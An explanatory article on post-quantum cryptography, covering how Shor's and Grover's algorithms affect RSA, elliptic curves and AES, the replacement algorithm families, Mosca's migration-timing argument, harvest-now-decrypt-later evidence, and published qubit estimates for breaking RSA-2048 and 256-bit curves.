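# Post-quantum cryptography: preparing for quantum computers that do not yet exist

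## What would a quantum computer break, and what would replace it?

Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and digital signature methods designed to withstand attacks by both quantum and ordinary computers. It is meant to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC), the two main older families of public-key algorithms, which protect web traffic, software updates, payments and much else. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, physical systems that can hold a weighted combination of 0 and 1, and computes by making those combinations interfere with one another. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, which describes work first presented in 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor proved that such a machine could solve the two mathematical problems on which RSA and ECC rest. Nobody has yet built one large enough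 to do this, but governments and companies are already replacing the algorithms.

### What happens in an ordinary web connection

When a browser opens a bank's website, the two computers have usually never shared a secret, and everything they send passes through equipment owned by strangers. They protect the traffic with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual cipher is AES, with a key of 128 or 256 bits. It is fast and strong, but both computers need the same key before they can start.

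A browser and a server use key exchange to agree on an AES key. The browser's opening message carries a public value computed from a random private number, and the server replies with a public value of its own. Each side combines its private number with the other's public value to get the same secret, then derives the AES key from it. Small numbers are enough to illustrate the original method, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976. Both sides agree openly on the prime 23 and the base 5. The browser privately picks 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶ on division by 23, which is 8. The server privately picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. The browser raises 19 to the 6th power, the server raises 8 to the 15th, and both get a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, and to learn the secret must work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of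 8. This is the discrete logarithm problem. It is easy to solve when the prime is 23, but no known method is practical on ordinary computers when the prime is well chosen and has over 600 digits.

ECC applies the same idea to the points of a curve, where the problem is harder, so the keys can be shorter. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve. The base point P is public, the private key is a number m, and the public key is the point Q obtained by adding P to itself m times. Anyone who can recover m from P and Q has the private key.

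Key exchange alone does not verify the server's identity, so an attacker in the middle could run one exchange with the browser and another with the bank. To prevent this, the server also signs the opening messages with a private key. The browser checks the signature using the public key in the bank's certificate, which a certificate authority has signed. Phones and laptops check software updates in much the same way.

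Many of those signatures use RSA, whose public key contains the product of two secret primes. If the primes are 61 and 53, the product is 3,233. The owner publishes 3,233 and an exponent, say 17, and keeps a private exponent, 2,753, which undoes the effect of the public one. This works because 17 × 2,753 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1), which only someone who knows the primes can calculate. Anyone who factors the public number can therefore work out the private key. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) puts the best classical attack on a 2048-bit key, the common size, at about 2¹¹² operations.

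### Shor's algorithm, with 21 as the example

Number theorists knew before Shor that anyone who can find the period of a certain sequence can also factor. To factor n, pick a number x that shares no factor with it and write down the remainders of successive powers of x on division by n. Sooner or later the sequence comes back to 1 and repeats. With n = 21 and x = 2:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
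|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 2 to that power | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The period, r, is 6, so 21 divides 2⁶ − 1, which is 63. As a difference of squares, 63 factors into (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1), or 7 × 9. Since 21 divides this product but neither 7 nor 9, each must share a factor greater than 1 with 21. The greatest common divisor of 7 and 21 is 7, and that of 9 and 21 is 3, so the factors of 21 are 7 and 3. Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly even for enormous numbers.

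Some choices of x fail. With x = 4, the period is 3, which is odd and can't be halved. With x = 5, the period is 6, but 5³ leaves a remainder of 20, one short of 21, so the common divisors are 1 and 21, which don't help factor 21. Shor showed that for a product of two different odd primes, a random x succeeds at least half the time, so a few attempts are enough.

All of this is ordinary arithmetic except for finding r. For a 2048-bit number the period can itself run to hundreds of digits, and no ordinary computer could write out the sequence until it repeats. Shor's quantum procedure does only this one job:

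1. Choose q, a power of two between n² and 2n². For 21 that is 512. Put a first register of qubits into an equal combination of every exponent from 0 to 511.
2. Compute the remainder of 2 to that exponent in a second register. The machine now holds all 512 exponents, each with its own remainder. Popular accounts often stop here and conclude that a quantum computer tries every answer at once, but a measurement at this point would return one random exponent and its remainder, which anyone could have calculated on paper.
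3. Suppose a measurement of the second register gives 8. The first register then holds only the exponents that lead to 8, namely 3, 9, 15 and so on up to 507. They lie 6 apart, but reading the register would give just one of them and destroy the rest.
4. Apply the quantum Fourier transform to the first register. Each possible output c, again from 0 to 511, now receives a contribution from every surviving exponent, and each contribution behaves like an arrow that turns by a fixed angle from one exponent to the next. If 6c is close to a multiple of 512, the arrows point almost the same way and add up. For most other values of c they point in all directions and largely cancel.
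5. Measure. The result usually falls on or beside a multiple of 512/6, that is 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 or 427.

Suppose the machine returns 427. The fraction 427/512 is about 0.834, and the closest fraction with a denominator below 21 is 5/6. The denominator, 6, is the candidate period, and it passes the check because 2⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 21. A reading of 171 would give 1/3 instead. The candidate 3 fails the check, but doubling it gives 6, which passes. A reading of 0 gives no information, so the operator runs the machine again.

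Longer keys are a poor defence against Shor's algorithm because the number of steps it needs grows relatively slowly with key length. By Shor's analysis, doubling the number of digits multiplies the quantum steps by about eight with schoolbook multiplication, and by little more than four with the fastest multiplication method he considered. The number of steps on a classical computer grows far more steeply.

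A two-dimensional version of Shor's algorithm computes discrete logarithms. To find the r for which 5 to the power r leaves a remainder of 8, the machine takes a combination of all pairs of exponents (a, b) and computes 5 to the power a, divided by 8 to the power b. Because 8 is itself 5 to the power r, the result depends only on a − rb. Pairs that give the same result therefore lie on lines with slope r, which two Fourier transforms reveal. On an elliptic curve, the machine adds multiples of P and Q instead, but the method is otherwise the same. Zhang and colleagues have since proved, in a proof verified by the proof checker Lean, that an error-free machine running the algorithm would recover a factor of an RSA-2048 key, or the private number behind a P-256 key, with probability at least two thirds. Whether anyone can build such a machine remains an open question.

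### Why AES and hashing survive

Symmetric ciphers have no comparable period to find. The best general quantum attack on them is Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm, which finds one marked item among N in roughly √N steps, where an ordinary search needs about N. It reduces an attack on AES-128 from 2¹²⁸ trial keys to about 2⁶⁴ evaluations of the cipher. *Post-Quantum Cryptography, Explained* (Cintas, 2026) rightly describes even the common summary, that Grover's algorithm halves the security level, as pessimistic.

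Quantum key search gains less from extra machines than ordinary search does, because its steps must run in sequence. Splitting a search among a million ordinary computers makes it a million times faster, but splitting it among a million quantum computers makes it only a thousand times faster, since each still needs about as many steps as the square root of the number of keys in its share. If a quantum computer could run AES once per microsecond, it would need over half a million years to find one AES-128 key, and a million such machines would still need nearly six centuries. That speed is a very generous assumption, since Żarski and colleagues allow a microsecond for a single round of error correction. NIST, the US standards institute, therefore still approves AES-128, though several national agencies recommend AES-256 for data that must stay secret for a long time.

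Hash functions, which reduce any file to a short fingerprint, are in a similar position. Grover's algorithm would still need on the order of 2¹²⁸ steps to find an input that matches a given 256-bit fingerprint. In the web connection, then, a quantum computer would break the key exchange and the signatures but not the encryption of the traffic itself. The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) concluded that an adversary who could run Shor's algorithm would defeat every key exchange then in practical use.

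### The machine that would be needed

Shor wrote in the 1990s that nobody knew how to build a quantum computer. He named imprecise operations and decoherence (the loss of quantum states through contact with the environment) as the main obstacles, and they still are. Estimates of the attack commonly assume that a hardware operation fails about once in a thousand tries, while one factoring run on RSA-2048 takes about 2.7 billion of its most resource-intensive logic operations. Without error correction, errors would ruin the calculation almost immediately.

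Engineers distinguish physical qubits, the noisy hardware units, from logical qubits, each of which combines many physical ones to detect and correct errors. Qubit counts in headlines are nearly always counts of physical qubits. Today's devices have hundreds to a few thousand of these, according to Żarski and colleagues. Breaking RSA or ECC would take one thousand to a few thousand logical qubits, which on most published designs would require hundreds of thousands of physical qubits or more.

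Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum from the White House budget director to federal agencies, defined a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) as one powerful and sophisticated enough to decrypt data under many common forms of cryptography and defeat existing checks of identity. Its owner could then impersonate people or take control of devices. (NIST also calls it a "cryptanalytically" relevant quantum computer.) The definition describes what the machine can do and sets no minimum number of qubits. As of December 2026, no public evidence suggests that a CRQC exists. Vought described it as "not yet known to exist", which allows for the possibility that a government has kept one secret. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that experts thought quantum computers were still years from use outside research laboratories.

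### The families of replacement

The replacements run on existing phones and servers, without quantum hardware. They do the same two jobs, key exchange and signatures, but rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with a quantum computer.

Some of these problems were used in cryptography well before Shor's result, but RSA overshadowed the schemes built on them for years because their keys or signatures were so large. Cryptographers generally credit Daniel J. Bernstein with coining the term "post-quantum cryptography" in the early 2000s. The field's first dedicated workshop, PQCrypto 2006, met in Leuven, Belgium, in May of that year. Researchers usually sort the schemes into five main families.

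Lattice schemes hide a secret in a grid of points with hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is very hard without a good description of the grid. These schemes are fast and fairly compact, and they include the main new standards, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a quantum attack on some lattices of the kind these standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by outside cryptographers, judged that the attack needs far too many computing resources to threaten the standards at present.

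Code-based schemes use error-correcting codes to encrypt messages. The sender deliberately adds errors to a message, and only the holder of the private key knows the structure that lets a computer remove them efficiently. Robert McEliece proposed the first such scheme in 1978, and it has resisted attack well, but public keys in its modern version start at about 260 kilobytes. The newer HQC has much smaller public keys.

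Hash-based schemes provide only signatures. The signer publishes hashes of secret values and later reveals some of those values, chosen according to the message, so a forger would have to reverse the hash function. These schemes are the most conservative choice because they need little beyond a sound hash function, but their signatures are large, at roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes under the SLH-DSA standard.

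Multivariate schemes rely on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations in many unknowns at once. They tend to have very short signatures but large public keys. Ordinary algebraic methods broke Rainbow, once a leading candidate, but NIST is still considering four other multivariate designs.

Isogeny schemes use maps between elliptic curves and are attractive because their keys are small. An attacker sees two curves and must find the map that connects them, which is a different problem from the discrete logarithm that Shor's algorithm solves. In 2022, researchers found a fast attack on SIKE, the best-known isogeny key exchange, and recovered a key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary, non-quantum processor. SQIsign, a signature scheme that relies on different assumptions, is still a candidate. Żarski and colleagues point out that "quantum-resistant" does not mean that anyone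 has proved a scheme safe against quantum computers.

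## Why prepare before the machine exists?

The case for replacing RSA and ECC before anyone can break them rests mainly on a comparison of three lengths of time from Michele Mosca's *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015). X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years migration to new encryption will take, and Z is the number of years until a CRQC exists. By Mosca's inequality, if X + Y is greater than Z, some of the data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

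An organisation will keep using its old encryption for Y more years, and its data must stay secret for X years after being sent. An attacker who has recorded the traffic will be able to read it Z years from now. Any data sent under the old encryption more than Z − X years from now will become readable while it must still be secret. The organisation stops using that encryption after Y years, so some of its traffic is at risk if Y > Z − X, or equivalently X + Y > Z. The number of years of traffic at risk is X + Y − Z.

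Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital needs 8 years to migrate and a CRQC is 15 years away. If the hospital's medical records must stay secret for 25 years, X + Y is 33, which exceeds Z by 18. The traffic at risk runs from ten years ago to eight years from now. Migrating overnight would protect the next eight years of traffic but not the past ten, because attackers may already have recorded that earlier traffic.

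The result is very different for a session token, the random string that a website gives a browser after login so that the user doesn't have to keep typing a password. A token might expire after a day. Eight years and a day is well short of 15 years, so a recorded token will be useless long before anyone can decrypt it.

### When nobody knows Z

Shaw (2026) called Mosca's inequality "a binary rule on a point estimate" in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*. The natural fix is to treat Z as uncertain and estimate the probability that it is smaller than X + Y.

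That requires a probability distribution for Z. The 26 experts surveyed for Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* put the chance of a CRQC at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. (Mosca runs the security company that conducted the survey, and the next section assesses such forecasts.) Shaw fitted one Weibull curve, a standard formula for waiting times, to the low ends of those ranges and another to the high ends. The probability that the machine arrives within t years is 1 − exp(−(t/α)^β), with α = 17.90 and β = 1.912 for the low curve, and α = 13.18 and β = 1.433 for the high curve.

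Payment-card records that must stay secret for 5 years, with the same 8-year migration, have an X + Y of 13. Their chance of exposure is 1 − exp(−(13/17.90)^1.912) = 0.42 on the low curve and 0.62 on the high curve. These records would count as safe under Mosca's inequality with Z fixed at 15, even though the odds of exposure are roughly even.

| Data | X | X + Y | Verdict if Z is 15 | Probability that Z is below X + Y |
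|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session token | 1 day | 8 years | Safe | 19–39% |
| Payment-card record | 5 years | 13 years | Safe | 42–62% |
| Medical record | 25 years | 33 years | Exposed | 96–98% |

The figure for the token is the chance that the machine arrives before the migration ends, and recordings don't affect it. Even then, an attacker would have to break each key within the single day that the token is valid. The figure for the medical record depends on extrapolating the curve far beyond the fifteen years the experts were asked about. The formula also assumes that somebody eventually builds the machine, so anyone who sees a one-in-five chance that nobody ever will can't put the figure above 80%. For most hospitals, this limit would make little difference to the decision.

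The same arithmetic applies to official deadlines. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, treats any published deadline as an implicit choice of how much risk to accept. It argues that a single deadline for everyone may be defensible for short-lived data but gives long-lived data too little protection.

### Why signatures are different

A browser checks a bank's signature only while it is connecting. Someone who acquires a CRQC in 2041 could work out the bank's private key and impersonate the bank from then on, but could not deceive a customer in 2026. X is therefore irrelevant to signatures, and the danger is that Y exceeds Z, so that browsers and other software still accept the old signatures when the machine arrives. Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, warned that in this case systems would "collapse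 in Z years with no quick fix".

*Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (Mosca, 2015), an article for practitioners, compared the CRQC to a universal lock pick and argued that sensible people would change their locks before the first break-in. The comparison suits signatures better than encryption, because attackers may already have copied encrypted data to decrypt once a CRQC exists.

Cryptocurrencies face almost only the signature problem, because owners authorise payments by signing them and the ledger is already public. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) compares when Bitcoin and Ethereum would finish migrating with when a CRQC might arrive. A migration started in 2026 would finish around 2029–2031, well before a CRQC in 2035. Among the scenarios tested, migration finished too late only when it started around 2033 and the CRQC arrived early. These results treat 2035 as an early date, but some companies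 now plan for an earlier one.

For keys that nobody can replace, *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026) replaces Mosca's secrecy period, X, with the working life of the device or trusted key. For example, the maker of an electricity meter may build a public key into the chip, and the meter will then accept any software update whose signature passes a check against that key. If the maker needs 3 years to ship meters with a post-quantum key and each meter lasts 20, the total is 23 years. If a CRQC arrived in year 15, the last of the old meters would be open to forged updates for their final eight years. Root certificates, the long-lived keys that phones and browsers trust without further proof, raise the same difficulty wherever the owner can't update the device. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta,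 *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, 2026).

Most early plans put encryption first because attackers can already record traffic to decrypt later. *Google's Threat model for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schmieg, Kölbl and Endignoux, 2024) named this as the main motive for adoption up to then. In March 2026, Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* still described encryption as a present problem and signatures as a future one, but announced that the company would now prioritize authentication. The network company Cloudflare took this as a sign that Google was worried about a CRQC as early as 2030. The change makes sense if Z has fallen close to Y, because an attacker who can sign software updates can take over the machines that install them, which is worse than recording another year of traffic.

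### Is anyone harvesting?

Recording encrypted traffic now to read it once a CRQC exists is called "harvest now, decrypt later". The attacker must keep the key-exchange messages as well as the encrypted data. Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, rehearsed the attack on four common internet protocols. They recorded connections, supplied the private keys that a quantum computer would have computed, and decrypted the recordings in every case, so the rest of the attack is routine once an attacker has those keys.

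In a December 2026 press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA stated that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt it later. The quoted sentence names no country or incident. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, was more guarded in 2023. He told the magazine Tech Monitor that it was prudent to assume that hostile actors may be storing encrypted data, calling this "at least a sensible working assumption".

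The firmest public evidence concerns the United States. Federal law generally bars intelligence agencies from keeping certain intercepted communications for more than five years, but under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications* the limit does not apply to enciphered ones. Leaked NSA procedures, reproduced by the blog emptywheel (2013), allow the agency to keep enciphered messages for as long as they are useful for codebreaking. An NSA records schedule published by the National Archives has a similar rule. These documents show that keeping unreadable messages is normal practice for at least one large agency, and its rivals probably do the same. They do not show how many messages the agency keeps or whether it plans to use a quantum computer.

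Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, pointed Tech Monitor to a precedent, the Venona project, in which American codebreakers spent decades decrypting Soviet messages captured during the Second World War.

Strange diversions of internet traffic are weaker evidence. In 2016 traffic from Canada to South Korea repeatedly travelled through China, and in 2020 data from more than 200 networks passed through Russia. Yuval Shavitt of Tel Aviv University, who studies such diversions, told Tech Monitor that their purpose was "beyond our ability to investigate". Some diversions have innocent causes, such as configuration mistakes.

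Better evidence of harvesting may never appear, because a device on an optical fibre can divert a little of the light without either end of the connection noticing. *You Cannot Detect Harvest Now, Decrypt Later (HNDL)*, an essay on a consultant's website, gives three historical cases, all exposed by insiders: the American tap on a Soviet undersea cable in the 1970s, the NSA's splitter in an AT&T building in San Francisco, and GCHQ's collection from transatlantic cables. The absence of a proven case of harvesting is therefore weak evidence against it. But the same reasoning could explain away a lack of evidence even if the claim were false. Bulk interception is documented, and so is a policy of long retention in one country, but large-scale storage for a future quantum computer is a plausible inference.

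### What it costs, and what is worth keeping

A large state can afford the storage. Blanco-Romero and colleagues started from about 8.8 zettabytes (8.8 billion terabytes) of internet traffic a year and a cloud price of $12.16 to keep a terabyte for a year. Storing 1% of a year's traffic would cost $1.1 billion annually, and storing all of it would cost $107 billion. The attacker must keep paying for old recordings while adding new ones, so collecting 1% of traffic for ten years would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion in total. Tape is much cheaper. Blanco-Romero and colleagues price the bare medium at $5.25 per terabyte, so the tapes for 1% of one year's traffic would be a one-time cost of about $460 million.

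Those totals leave out the cost of interception, which may be the larger obstacle. They also apply to an attacker with no particular target. An organisation that sends a terabyte of encrypted data a day produces 365 terabytes a year, which would cost about $4,400 to store at the same cloud price.

Decryption will be the most demanding part of the attack. Modern protocols run a new key exchange for each connection, so each recorded session needs its own run of Shor's algorithm. If a run took an hour, one machine could decrypt 8,760 sessions a year, while Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimate that the world produces around ten trillion sessions a day. An older mode, in which the browser encrypts the secret directly with the server's RSA key, is far more vulnerable because breaking that one key opens every session that used it. Defenders can make decryption take even more work without a new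 algorithm by changing keys more often. In tests with SSH, a protocol for controlling remote computers, frequent key changes meant an attacker would have to break 37 keys to read one 5-megabyte session, and added only about 2% to the data sent.

An attacker who can perform so few decryptions will want secrets that stay sensitive for a long time. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum* (2026) takes its secrecy periods from laws and published rules. American national-security information has declassification tiers of 25, 50 and 75 years. Health data should stay private for the patient's lifetime, and a lawyer's duty of confidence continues after the client's death. Payment-card data stay sensitive for perhaps five to ten years.

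### Is it worth the money?

Most intercepted traffic will be worthless to a spy in fifteen years, and much of it is worthless within a day. Schneier (2015), in *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, conceded that the NSA, unlike most companies and individuals, routinely has secrets to keep for decades, but he still advised everyone to migrate over the following decade or so. That advice is easy to defend for web traffic, because a few browser makers and server operators can change the key exchange for everybody without anyone having to sort valuable messages from trivial ones. It is harder to defend for a factory that would have to replace working equipment to protect sensor readings, unless the equipment also depends on digital signatures.

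Anderson called the quantum risk to civilian cryptography "vastly overhyped". He thought intelligence agencies were much more interested in exploiting existing flaws in telephone networks than in storing traffic for a quantum computer to decrypt. Money and skilled staff used for migration can't go toward fixing those flaws.

Shaw tried to settle this trade-off by expressing both risks in dollars per year of delay. The quantum risk is the value of the new data an organisation sends each year, multiplied by the share an attacker could record and by the probability that a CRQC arrives within the data's life and before an ordinary thief has taken the data. An organisation with poor everyday security therefore gains less from post-quantum encryption.

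Shaw applied the method to four publicly documented software systems. In a national identity system, Shaw estimated that delay in protecting the registration files sent from enrolment centres cost about $800,000 a year in quantum risk and $10,000 in ordinary risk. Counting the quantum risk moved those files from sixth to first on the list of fixes. In a banking system, it changed no priorities. In three of the four systems, it reordered the list less than a plausible disagreement between two analysts would. The dollar figures deserve little trust, because Shaw assumed the inputs from public documents and there is no record of actual losses to check the figures against. It is more believable that quantum risk dominates where data live for decades, cross networks that outsiders can record, and attract few ordinary thieves.

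The exercise also weakens the argument for fixing present flaws before addressing quantum risk. In Shaw's model, finishing either category before starting the other cost between 27% and 150% more than the best order. For data that must last 30 to 50 years, the arrival date hardly affected the result, because a CRQC was almost certain to arrive in time on every curve Shaw used. Someone who doubts that the machine will ever exist would reject that premise. The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson, who in 2016 expected no quantum computer for a hundred years, still treated migration as insurance and asked his audience what premium they would pay.

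Switching early carries the risk that the new algorithms may be worse than the old ones. Researchers broke SIKE and Rainbow after both had reached the late rounds of NIST's selection. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How fear of future quantum hacks could expose sensitive data now* (2023) argued that premature use of SIKE on critical systems could have been disastrous. An organisation that had switched to SIKE alone in 2021 to guard against a possible future attack would have been vulnerable to a practical one the following year. Replacing the algorithm afterwards would not have protected traffic already recorded, so switching too early can do the same irreversible damage as switching too late.

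Engineers can reduce this risk by combining an old and a new algorithm so that an attacker must break both, though this approach is itself disputed. They can also start with work that doesn't commit them to an algorithm, such as finding where their systems use RSA and ECC and making those parts replaceable. In his 2017 talk, Mosca warned that rushing the migration would be expensive and disruptive and would "lead to vulnerable implementations". He saw this as a reason to start early, while there was still time to avoid rushing.

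## When might a code-breaking quantum computer arrive?

Evidence on the arrival date comes from engineers' calculations of how large a machine Shor's algorithm needs and experts' guesses about when somebody will build one. The calculated requirements have fallen much faster than the hardware has improved. The lowest published requirement for breaking RSA-2048 fell from 20 million physical qubits in 2019 to about 23,000 in October 2026, although the smallest figures assume components that nobody has yet demonstrated.

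### How engineers size the machine

A resource estimate starts with the logical circuit, the program as an error-free machine would run it. Engineers count its logical qubits and its Toffoli gates, which account for most of the running time. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. Engineers then choose an error-correcting code, usually the surface code, which spreads each logical qubit over a square patch of physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures small groups of neighbouring qubits in the patch, which reveals errors without revealing the stored data. Each round of measurements is called a cycle.

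As a patch gets wider, its failure rate falls exponentially, while the number of physical qubits it needs grows only with the square of its width. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a deliberately simplified example for RSA-2048 that uses 4,096 logical qubits, each on a patch of 27 by 27, or 729, physical qubits, for a total of about 3 million physical qubits.

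Gidney (2025), a researcher at Google, calculated the requirements in full in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. The paper assumes a flat grid in which each qubit interacts only with its neighbours, one error per thousand operations, a cycle of one microsecond, and control electronics that react within ten microseconds. One run of the algorithm takes about 12 hours and uses fewer than 1,600 logical qubits. At a million cycles a second, that gives about 7 × 10¹³ occasions on which a logical qubit could fail. If the probability of failure on each occasion is 10⁻¹⁵, the whole run finishes without an error 93% of the time. A surface-code patch of width 25 is reliable enough and uses 1,352 physical qubits, including measuring qubits and spacing. Idle logical qubits can be stored in a denser code that uses 430 physical qubits each.

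| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Working memory | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Computing area | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Total | 1,537 | | 897,864 |

Gidney estimated the running time by counting steps. Each run has about 20 million additions, table lookups and similar steps, most of which take about 2 milliseconds. This version of the algorithm needs about nine successful runs to factor one number, so the total is just under five days. Gidney rounded the results up to a million qubits and a week.

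### Trading qubits for time

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) made the same hardware assumptions in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* and estimated that 20 million qubits would be needed. Their circuit kept several 2,048-bit numbers in quantum memory, which took about 6,200 logical qubits. Gidney's later circuit, which adapts a method by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, never holds the full result. It works through thousands of small primes one at a time, calculating the remainder on division by each and adding its contribution to a running total of only 33 bits. The total is approximate, but accurate enough to reveal the period. The later circuit uses 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, compared with about 2.6 billion for the 2019 circuit and 2 trillion for the method it adapts.

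Two estimates from 2026 also changed the hardware assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) replaced the surface code with quantum low-density parity-check (QLDPC) codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block but need connections between distant physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced ordinary qubits with cat qubits, superconducting circuits that store their state in a microwave field. Ordinary qubits are prone to both bit flips and phase flips, but in a cat qubit bit flips become exponentially rarer as the field gets stronger, so the code has to correct only phase flips.

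| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Qubits × days | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million | Flat grid, neighbour connections, 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond cycle |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | 4.5 million | The same |
| Webster and colleagues | Under 100,000 | About a month | About 3 million | Same error rate and cycle, but connections between distant qubits |
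| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 | Cat qubits, 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips during the run, 1-microsecond cycle |

The fourth column gives qubits multiplied by days, a rough measure of the total work. Between 2019 and 2025 the number of qubits fell by a factor of twenty but the work fell by only a third, so most of the reduction in qubits came from running the computation for longer. The reduction still matters, because an attacker who can build only a million qubits would be willing to wait a week.

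Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that using 27 times as many cat qubits would cut the running time from 3.14 days to 75 minutes, while using 6% fewer would lengthen it to eight days. The possible savings in qubits are small because the memory for the logical qubits takes up most of the machine and cannot shrink much further.

The large drop in work in the last row depends on the cat qubits having "no bit flips", which here means that a qubit goes about a hundred years between flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval were only an hour, Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that a second layer of correction would raise the total to about 45,000. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits.

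Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, objected that the Pinnacle design needs ten connections per qubit, and that its codes lack both extensive simulations and an efficient decoder, the program that works out from the measurements which errors occurred. They argued that a plain grid of half a million qubits may be easier to build than a smaller but more intricate machine. Most of them work at Google, which makes plain grids, so neither side is neutral. But their objection seems sound, because a qubit count means little unless the requirements for each qubit are also given.

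Speed also varies with the hardware. Superconducting and photonic machines have "fast clocks", while trapped ions and neutral atoms (single atoms held in place by light) work 100 to 1,000 times more slowly. With a cycle of a millisecond instead of a microsecond, Webster and colleagues' design would need 9.5 million qubits to factor RSA-2048 in a month, or 2.7 million if errors were a tenth as common. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) puts the requirement for neutral atoms at only 67,000 to 102,000 qubits, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel.

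### Why elliptic curves would probably fall first

RSA keys are long because ordinary computers are fairly good at factoring. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares factoring with attacks on elliptic curves. The best classical factoring method exploits the structure of the problem and takes less than exponential time, so designers use bigger numbers. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for elliptic curves in general. The number of steps in the best attack is roughly the square root of the number of points on the curve, or about 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit curve, so a short key is enough.

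Against ordinary computers, the elliptic curve P-256 is stronger than RSA-2048. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, however, would break P-256 with far less work than RSA-2048, because the work required depends mainly on the length of the numbers, and P-256 uses 256-bit numbers while RSA-2048 uses 2,048-bit ones.

Elliptic-curve cryptography is easier to break than RSA mainly because the computation is shorter. Arithmetic on a curve is more complicated than the multiplication used in RSA, so each bit of the key takes more logical qubits. For secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses, Babbush and colleagues have two circuits. The smaller needs 1,200 logical qubits but runs 90 million Toffoli gates, while the faster runs only 70 million and needs 1,450 qubits. Gidney's RSA circuit uses about as many logical qubits but over seventy times as many gates. The shorter computation also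 means that each logical qubit needs less protection from errors.

| Estimate for a 256-bit curve | Hardware assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting flat grid, 0.1% errors, 10-microsecond reaction time | Under 500,000 qubits, 18–23 minutes |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* | Movable neutral atoms, high-density codes | About 19,000 qubits, or 26,000 with more done in parallel |
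| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits, as for RSA | At most about 30,000 qubits, about 1 hour |

The cat-qubit machine needs slightly more qubits for the elliptic curve than for RSA but finishes about seventy times sooner. Pappalardo and colleagues reused components designed for RSA and present the figure as an upper bound.

Half of the computation in Google's design depends only on the curve, so an attacker could do that part beforehand and then break a newly revealed key in 9 to 12 minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might sometimes redirect a payment before it is recorded. A slow-clock machine could attack only keys that stay exposed for days or longer. A machine that took 18 minutes per key could decrypt about 29,000 recorded web sessions a year.

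Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits because they consider it prudent to stop giving attackers such details. They instead released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to convince others that a statement is true without revealing why. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size that correctly adds points on the curve for most inputs, based on a test of 9,000 random ones. It does not cover the conversion to half a million physical qubits, so readers must judge that step from the stated assumptions. If other groups do the same, the public will know less about the best attacks than it has for the past thirty years.

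### The present gap

In June 2026, *Quantum Horizon* put the best quantum computers at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones. Google's attack on elliptic-curve cryptography would need over 400 times as many physical qubits and at least 12 times as many logical ones.

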